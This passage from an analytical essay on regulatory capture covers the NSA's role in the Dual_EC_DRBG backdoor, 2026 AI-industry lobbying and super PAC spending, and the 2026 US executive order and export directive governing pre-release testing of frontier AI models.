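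Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, reported the possible trapdoor to a US standards committee in 2005, by Kelsey's account. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for government certification. It also thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own. NIST added instructions for this but advised against it. Its certification rules accepted only the NSA's points, so a company that wanted to sell certified cryptography to the government couldn't use the safer option of generating its own.

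Researchers also found a more ordinary flaw, a measurable bias in the outputs. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, reported it to NIST in March 2006, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his result in May. The obvious repair, releasing far fewer bits at each step, would also have closed the trapdoor, because an attacker can't try 2¹²⁸ values. NIST published the standard in June without making the change.

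### The warning, the documents and the contract

At a cryptography conference in August 2007, Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, explained that whoever had chosen P and Q might be able to predict the generator's output. They said they weren't accusing NIST of planting a back door. When the cryptographer Bruce Schneier urged people not to use the algorithm, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and would keep the algorithm in the standard. Most cryptographers assumed the matter would end there, because the algorithm was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and nobody seemed to have a reason to choose it.

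In September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian published reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm in a NIST standard, and the agency had privately called its effort to get the standard adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse". Within days NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm. NIST's certification records showed that dozens of commercial libraries included it.

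That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE. This was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. RSA categorically denied that it had entered a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew to be flawed, or had ever intended to weaken its products. It said it had chosen the algorithm in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and had relied on NIST's judgment after the 2007 warning. NIST removed the algorithm from its draft guidance in April 2014 and from the final standard in 2015.

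### What the record proves

Nobody disputes the trapdoor, which follows from the algorithm's mathematics. Emails and named officials establish that the NSA supplied the algorithm and the points and blocked the safer way of choosing Q. The $10 million is less certain, because Reuters relied on unnamed sources and RSA, which doesn't discuss customers' contracts, neither confirmed nor denied the sum. RSA did deny knowing about the trapdoor or intending to weaken its products, and no public evidence contradicts that denial.

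Nobody outside the agency has shown that the NSA kept d or used it to read anyone's messages. The case that it meant to is circumstantial but strong. In addition to the memos and the email about Q, two later events would have helped an attacker who knew d:

- In March 2007 NIST revised the standard. Under the 2006 version, software that mixed in extra input at each request often broke the link between a visible output and the next state. The revision added a state update that restored the link. The official reason was to protect earlier numbers if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have given better protection and kept the trapdoor broken.
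- In 2008 an NSA employee and an outside engineer proposed that secure web connections should reveal longer random values. The Defense Department funded the work. The stated rationale was "cryptographic parity", a phrase that the proposal never defined. Longer values would have cut the cost of a typical attack by a factor of about 65,000. The internet's standards body never adopted the proposal, but BSAFE included it as an option.

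Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a more innocent account in 2014. He said the agency wanted the algorithm for its own equipment and expected nobody else to adopt something so slow and ugly. Other users could have chosen their own points, although the certification rules made this impractical for many vendors. George's account might explain why the NSA wanted the algorithm in the standard, but not why it would pay RSA to make it the default for everyone else. Michael Wertheimer, a former head of research at the agency, wrote in 2015 that its failure to drop support after the 2007 warning was "regrettable", but he did not concede that the trapdoor was deliberate.

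If the inference about intent is right, this case meets the definition of capture by agencies more fully than the 737 MAX case meets the definition of capture by companies. The NSA gained a capability, and a public standard and a commercial product changed in a way that worked against NIST's duty to publish secure standards. The legal position is less clear, because Congress had told NIST to consult the NSA and had funded, through the classified budget, the NSA's wider program of influencing commercial encryption. Some people outside the agency therefore knew of the program in general terms, but the software companies and their customers, who bore the risk, did not.

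Users also faced a risk from other attackers. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with the code of its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q, and the intruder had replaced it with another Q, presumably one whose key the intruder knew. The intruder needed no secret from the NSA because the standard's design already contained the weakness.

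### Why the usual checks failed

NIST could not evaluate the algorithm the NSA had given it. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the NSA claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States. In an internal draft, Kelsey marked a passage on the algorithm's security with "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "one of the NSA guys". This was honest and sensible for a generalist, but it meant that the NSA helped review an algorithm it had supplied.

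The NSA replied that it had generated the points by a classified method, so NIST could not ask for details and had no way to verify the points. It could only trust the answer or reject the points. A designer can prove that there is no secret key by deriving the points from a published seed, and the NSA would have lost nothing by doing this if it had no use for the key.

To RSA, the NSA was both a paying customer and a respected authority. Reuters reported that the deal raised no alarm partly because business managers handled it. RSA could then point to NIST's approval, while NIST was relying on the NSA. An official told Reuters that the NSA had cited early use of the algorithm within the government when it argued for NIST's approval. RSA, NIST and the NSA all appeared to have endorsed the algorithm, but their confidence in it came largely from the NSA.

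Some of the people who found the trapdoor had little reason to object publicly. Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom had found it by January 2005, and they applied for a patent on ways to exploit or avoid it. The US patent office sent the application to the Defense Department, which, to its credit, recommended against keeping it secret. A full explanation of the trapdoor was therefore public by July 2006, but hardly anyone noticed it until 2013.

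### What NIST changed

In 2014 a panel of outside experts, including the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel, reviewed NIST's methods at the request of the institute's advisory committee. The committee concluded that NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice, but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it where necessary. It recommended hiring more cryptographers, working more with academics and reconsidering the legal requirement to consult the NSA. NIST then rewrote its procedures and promised to attribute to the NSA any algorithm the agency's staff contributed, and to acknowledge the agency's comments.

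Open competition was the more important safeguard, and NIST had used it before. It chose AES, the main US encryption standard, through an international contest that two Belgians won in 2000, but it hadn't used this method for random-number generators. In 2016 it called for proposals from anywhere in the world for post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, and it accepted 69 submissions. Outsiders then spent years attacking them. In 2022 one researcher broke a finalist in a weekend on a laptop, and two others broke another candidate in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published the first three standards in 2024.

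Inviting the public to attack a design tests it much better than asking its designer, but it doesn't remove the NSA's influence. NIST still consults the agency and makes the final choice itself. Bernstein, who contributed to several of the submissions, sued NIST in 2022 for records of the NSA's role.

### The December 2026 statement on deployed cryptography

On December 2, 2026, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed this in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first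 and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

There is a good case for this secrecy. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and nobody can take back an attack once it is public. Adversaries also store encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. Security researchers routinely tell the people who can repair a flaw before telling everyone else, and here users can start on the fix without knowing how the attack works. Anthropic has been willing to publish when the danger was small. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a weakened version of AES, neither of which affected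 systems in use.

Very few people can check the account. British cybersecurity officials have confirmed that the discovery exists, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. So has Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, who received a briefing. Other experts have to guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the wording of the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, but that RSA, the older encryption method after which the company is named, might be fine for now. Prince advised people to assume that both were affected. The disagreement matters to organizations deciding which systems to replace first.

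NIST could help settle this, since it is responsible for the civilian standards. By Soghoian's account, NIST's December 3 statement named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the private disclosures. He understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. The history of Dual_EC_DRBG makes some cryptographers reluctant to take the NSA's word. The NSA's advice surprised Schneier (2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*) because the new algorithms are still relatively young.

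Nothing public suggests that the companies or the agency have acted improperly. After 2007, the NSA went on supporting an algorithm with a known trapdoor, but this time it has so far urged people to abandon the weak systems. If they do, the agency would lose access to any messages it could read by exploiting those systems.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The agency, which also has a role in testing new AI models, is considering security clearances for people who do such research and a first look at any significant findings. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide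 "who sees what when". But in their joint statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

A first look would let the NSA warn the owners of vulnerable systems before an attack spreads. It would also give an agency that breaks codes temporary exclusive access to each new method. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on how long that access lasts and who else hears about the finding. Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers, allowing them to speak publicly, and making NIST the government's public voice on the subject. They could then confirm which systems are at risk without publishing the attack.

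## What studies have found about AI companies' influence on policy

Investigators reconstructed the Boeing and Dual_EC_DRBG cases from emails, test records and contracts. Few such records of AI policymaking are public, so researchers have mostly used interviews, news articles and financial disclosures. These sources show many attempts by companies to influence AI policy, but contain much less evidence about whether the attempts worked or whether they harmed the public.

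### What experts thought in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February of that year. They found candidates through employers, published lists of experts, web searches and referrals, and contacted nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Two of the interviews were with current or former congressional staffers, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of those ten were in Europe. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways companies can influence policy, then asked which mattered most and whether any were missing.

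Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, duties placed on the businesses that use a model rather than on its developer, and industry self-regulation. Only three discussed rules that keep out competitors, the outcome Stigler emphasized. One of them thought AI companies weren't seeking such rules because they hadn't yet commercialized their products successfully. That view was reasonable in early 2024, but it doesn't apply well to companies that now sell widely to businesses and governments.

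Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They also named 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but they agreed much less on the rest. This makes Carpenter and Moss's test harder to apply, because it starts with a specific statement of the public interest.

The table gives the number of interviews in which experts called a channel important, for some of the channels in the study.

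| Channel | Interviews | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that rules would lose the race with China; offering a company's voluntary policy as the model for a law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs; promoting scholars who already agree with the company |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of models and training data; publicizing only good uses |
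| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to well-known executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign contributions, speaking invitations |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending NIST large numbers of comments |
| Private threats | 0 | None |

These counts measure how widely a worry was shared among people who mostly watch the industry from outside, not how much any channel changed policy. The table the interviewer showed them also probably prompted some of their answers. The interviewees' specific comments are more useful. A congressional veteran said that companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The influence of status, one of Kwak's three mechanisms, came up in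 seven interviews, but nobody thought regulators identified with the AI industry as bank regulators had with banks.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, including by fully funding NIST, so that officials depend less on companies for facts. They also want research money and computing power that don't come from industry, stricter rules on the jobs officials take after leaving government, and a role for outside groups before anyone drafts a bill. They offer these remedies only as directions for further research. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure rules would be enough, and many thought that no targeted measure would do much about cultural capture.

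### What a hundred news articles show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, counted reported conduct instead of asking for opinions. A group of seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. From these discussions and earlier research, including work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, the team drew up 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories:

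- Direct influence on policy has four mechanisms, including lobbying and private meetings.
- Conflicting involvement has three, including the revolving door and officials who own part of a company they regulate.
- Market influence has four, such as industry groups that set standards without outsiders.
- Elusion of law has six, including breaking laws, twisting their meaning and retaliating against whistleblowers.
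- Epistemic and discourse influence has ten, including hype, playing down risks, and governments that repeat industry's arguments.

The researchers then applied the list to two sets of articles. The first set was 25 articles drawn at random from 100 that the experts had shared among themselves. The second was 75 Reuters stories about AI regulation from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article separately and recorded the mechanisms they saw.

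The researchers found 249 instances of capture, and none in 11 of the articles. Discourse influence and elusion of law were the most common categories. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17% of the articles and relied on contentious readings of them in 14%, mostly in disputes over antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor. Almost half of the articles contained an argument that the researchers took as a justification for capture. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation (16%) and that it is red tape (15%).

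How often a mechanism appeared depended heavily on who had chosen the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' set but only 3% of the Reuters set, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. The Reuters figure understates how common lobbying is, because news outlets cover lawsuits but not routine meetings between lobbyists and officials. The method may also have favored legal disputes, since "antitrust" was one of the words that could qualify a Reuters headline for the sample.

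Choosing the labels took a lot of judgment. At first, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels that one of them thought lacked evidence. The procedure was sensible, but another team could easily arrive at different totals.

The definition of capture matters even more. A company that infringes copyright may have broken the law, but this is capture only if it also leads officials to treat the company leniently. A minister who repeats an industry argument may simply agree with it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture or connect the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Their list of mechanisms is a useful guide for investigators, but the article counts are not the kind of evidence needed to support their conclusion that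 policymakers should treat the AI industry's influence as an emergency.

### Lobbying in 2026

Federal disclosures show how much AI companies spend on lobbying, one channel of influence. Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years.

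Lobbying spending kept growing in the third quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

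The published totals are not fully consistent. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. But POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million for the three companies that quarter, which would leave nearly $3 million for Nvidia, more than Anthropic could have spent. The two counts probably differ in what they include, but both show a steep rise.

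In lobbying reports, companies name the bills and subjects they discussed but don't have to disclose which side they took. Congress had at least 99 AI-related bills before it in October 2026, and the nonprofit American Action Forum classed about half of them as attempts to reduce harms from the technology. A company's spending on one of those bills could have supported or opposed it, since some AI companies favor more oversight, as POGO points out.

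### Rival political committees and the New York primary

Only four of the experts interviewed in 2024 considered donations an important way for AI companies to influence policy, though another expected them to become one. By 2026 money from the AI industry was supporting two rival networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company. Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

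Both networks say they want regulation. Leading the Future wants Congress to take the lead, and Public First says it favors tighter rules than its rival. Sledge (2026) analyzed federal election records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that the two had spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. As a state legislator, Bores had written a bill to regulate AI.

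*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, Associated Press, 2026) reports that six days before the vote, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores through a subsidiary, while groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to support him. It also reports that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million to support Bores. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026).

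Bores lost, as the donors who spent against him wanted, even though his supporters apparently spent more. His loss doesn't show how many votes the spending changed, because the race was crowded and he might have lost without any of the advertising. Bores had warned that the campaign against him would deter other legislators from regulating AI. That effect would matter more than one lost seat, but nobody seems to have measured it.

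The committees were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which the campaign finance experts he interviewed attributed to public hostility toward AI and data centers. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing figures from The Intercept, says that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26 and had reported $34 million in hand. The super PAC had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

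Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the AI committees lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and that most of the Republicans they backed also lost. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it was not a neutral judge, since it had spent the year fighting that campaign.

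Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the Public First network, according to the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, but Earle reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee backing Bores. The nonprofit could have met this condition by using other donors' money. Even so, a large gift for one purpose frees other funds for another, so the condition probably limits Anthropic's influence on elections less than it seems to.

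Spending on opposing sides makes it harder for one company to dominate the debate, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone represents the public. OpenAI's investors and Anthropic may disagree about safety rules and still share other interests, such as generous government contracts.

### The charge of capture as a lobbying tool

Opponents of regulation can also accuse its supporters of capture. Some members of Congress have suggested that Anthropic uses safety as a pretext to shut out rivals. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors whose accusations of capture suit their own interests. They cite L. Adler's 2021 article on Boston, where accusations of regulatory capture helped make deregulation of the ride-for-hire business look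 legitimate.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to regulate AI will turn to the dominant companies for expertise, and that those companies have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator partly because AI companies could capture it. It adds that other groups, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, also have a stake, because they have much to lose from AI.

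These are good reasons to design a regulator carefully, but a rule that helps Anthropic against its competitors might still make the public safer. Companies can also capture private auditors and standards bodies, and several experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about this.

Companies may also ask for rules sincerely. One of the 2024 interviewees thought that some companies regarded public safety as a priority. Another suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors' costs would rise but their own would not. The same company could have both motives.

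A company that sincerely wants a rule should ask for the same thing in private as in public. Wei and colleagues report that many supporters of AI regulation are much less supportive in private, and OpenAI, which has publicly called for regulation, lobbied the European Union not to class its GPT models as high risk. Emails, proposed amendments and meeting notes would be far more informative than spending totals for judging whether a company's support is sincere.

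It would also help to know who would pay for the rule. If a testing requirement applies only to the very largest models, most of the cost falls on the companies that already build them. If every developer needs a license, an established company with a large legal department has an advantage. A company that supports the testing requirement but opposes the license is probably not trying to exclude newcomers. Its position is also more credible if the company took it before having anything to gain, and if it supports giving the regulator enough money and staff to check its claims.

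Opponents of regulation should have to meet a similar standard. If they say a rule would protect incumbents, they should be able to name the provision responsible and propose a version without it. An opponent who rejects every version is probably objecting to regulation itself.

### The missing security agencies

Almost none of this research looks at defense or intelligence agencies. Wei and colleagues limited their study to harmful corporate influence on US policy for general-purpose AI, and they list no interviewee roles at security agencies. The military came up only in passing. One researcher complained that attention to text and image generation meant military, police and surveillance uses were ignored, and a think-tank expert predicted that hiring between government and AI companies might reach the scale seen in the defense industry.

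Birhane and colleagues hold governments partly responsible, but mainly for helping companies. Their 27 mechanisms cover companies that threaten governments economically but not agencies that threaten companies. According to one article they reviewed, the French developer Mistral formed a partnership with Helsing, a German defense company, to build closer ties with the German government. One reader labeled this economic coercion of the government, but the team dropped the label because there was no explicit threat. That seems right, but the example shows how poorly the categories fit defense work.

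Lobbying disclosures have a similar gap. The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts contacts that a company couldn't report without revealing legally protected information, so classified conversations with the NSA or the Pentagon can stay out of the filings. The act also doesn't cover an agency's requests to a company.

Both studies also gathered their evidence before the June 2026 executive order, so neither can show how companies influenced its framework for testing models. Researchers could conduct interviews like those from 2024 with former officials from the Pentagon, the NSA and CAISI, and with the company employees who dealt with them. Secrecy rules would prevent some from answering, but many could probably say who first proposed a change to a test, a contract or a product.

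## The 2026 US order on testing frontier models before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, has the NSA's director decide which new AI models are powerful enough for the government to examine before release. The companies that build those models helped shape the order's terms. Before the end of June, the government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third.

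### The procedure

The full text of the order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). One section gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a procedure with four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure what a model can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.
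2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building qualifies. Commentators generally read the order as leaving this decision to the NSA's director too.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can, among other things, protect critical infrastructure.

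Participation is voluntary, and a separate clause bars interpreting the section as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order doesn't mention CAISI, although it gives CAISI's parent, NIST, a consulting role.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order has no criteria for choosing these partners and no limit on how long they can have the model to themselves. A developer and the government could in principle restrict a model to these partners indefinitely, which would matter far more to competitors than a month's delay.

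### How 90 days became 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21, but he called off the ceremony. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and adds that several prominent tech executives had reportedly objected. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions reports that the president received calls from tech leaders and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar and still advised it.

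The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR reports that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and that some industry officials wanted 14. The only other notable difference BGR found was the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with winning the shorter period and keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. He and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for the clause against licensing. This account relies on an unnamed source, and Axios notes that Trump himself was not keen on the earlier version.

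The companies got much of what they wanted, but it is harder to say whether they captured the policy. Carpenter and Moss count a change as capture only if the industry's own actions caused it and it harmed the public interest. Sacks was advising the White House, so his part could count as the government changing its own mind. The harm is also uncertain, because a longer review gives defenders more time to repair software flaws that a model finds, but it delays a useful product and extends the NSA's early access. Unless someone can show that defenders needed more than 30 days, the cut in review time looks like successful lobbying and at most suspected capture.

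### Who helped to write the framework

The order directs the agencies to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". As Just Security notes, it names no other outside group. Elsewhere it lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organizations it is meant to protect, but it gives them no part in designing the framework.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 4, officials went through the finished text with more than ten companies, including those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent.

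The public has learned about the terms from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but that it does not clearly define either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit versions that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees can make only limited use of the model.

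The restriction on employees suggests that the companies didn't simply write their own rules. Developers rely on unreleased models for their own research, so they probably didn't ask for it.

*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but that officials told the companies they might add them. Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, champions open models, took part in the August meetings. Huang had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). These meetings suggest that Nvidia may have influenced the exemption, but there are also practical reasons for it. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and many of the strongest open models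 come from Chinese companies that have little reason to volunteer for testing.

It isn't clear whom the exemption helps. Open-weight developers avoid a delay, but Nolan found that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

The large companies also want different things from the federal government. According to 高, OpenAI wants a national standard that replaces state laws. Anthropic wants mandatory tests and wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and it would keep state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. Google proposes that an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the federal government, verify voluntary audits. A framework that suited all three would probably have to be vague.

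### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive. The 90-minute figure comes from Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a brief in the nonprofit's lawsuit for records about the framework. The directive barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the public version it had released that week. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

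This was the first known use of export controls for such a purpose, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, adds that the flaws in question were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too, though it appears to be summarizing Anthropic's account.

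Anthropic described the directive as a possible "misunderstanding" but also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government first let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for trusted partners, whom neither side named. In a June 30 letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a license for either model. Anthropic began restoring general access on July 1.

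The clause against licensing did not prevent this, because it limits only what its own section of the order authorizes, and the Commerce Department used a different power. Sacks and Baasch had therefore won the industry less protection than the clause's wording might suggest.

It is still hard to judge whether this was capture by an agency. The act is well documented, and the bureau cited a legal authority, but the government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time. The bureau is a civilian body, and the public doesn't know which security agencies, if any, asked it to act. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, so critics had grounds to suspect retaliation. But if the government had mainly wanted to punish the company, it probably would not have lifted the controls after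 18 days. It would help to know what, if anything, Anthropic promised in return.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the directive, on June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only as "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners". It said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all three statements.

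Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Protect Democracy describes them as "government-vetted", and 高 reports that officials approved them one by one. Officials who only received the list could object to a name in private, but if they had to approve every name, they were deciding which businesses could use a new commercial product.

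The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing fits, and Altman's complaint shows that the company would have preferred a full release. But OpenAI might also have taken the danger seriously, or decided that staying on good terms with the government was worth a delay of less than two weeks.

Of all these events, the GPT-5.6 request comes closest to the definition of capture by agencies. Officials changed the timing of a release through a private request, with no public order and before the framework existed. The case does not fully fit the definition, because nobody has said publicly which agency made the request, and nothing shows that the delay served an agency's own operations rather than public safety. OpenAI also disclosed the request on the day it complied, so it was more open than the companies involved were with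 customers in the Dual_EC_DRBG case.

### The secret framework

Officials finished the framework on time, at the end of July, but the White House decided not to publish it. The benchmark and its thresholds are classified. The framework itself was apparently unclassified in early August, when an unnamed official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking how it evaluates models and why it had restricted Anthropic's models.

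In September more than two dozen organizations asked the White House to release the text, Semafor reported. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, and the R Street Institute, which favors free markets.

Protect Democracy had requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7, and it sued on September 1. Two weeks later it narrowed its request to four categories:

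- the text of the framework
- the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury for finding and repairing software flaws
- documents that identify the trusted partners
- records of the legal authority for both programs

The two sides had reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But on October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld records, which includes a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited three exemptions, which cover classified material, material protected by another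 statute, and privileged or internal government documents.

This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government might have classified the framework afterward, or only part of it, and some company employees presumably hold security clearances. But officials had already discussed the text with the companies, so classifying it mainly keeps it from smaller developers, customers, Congress and the public.

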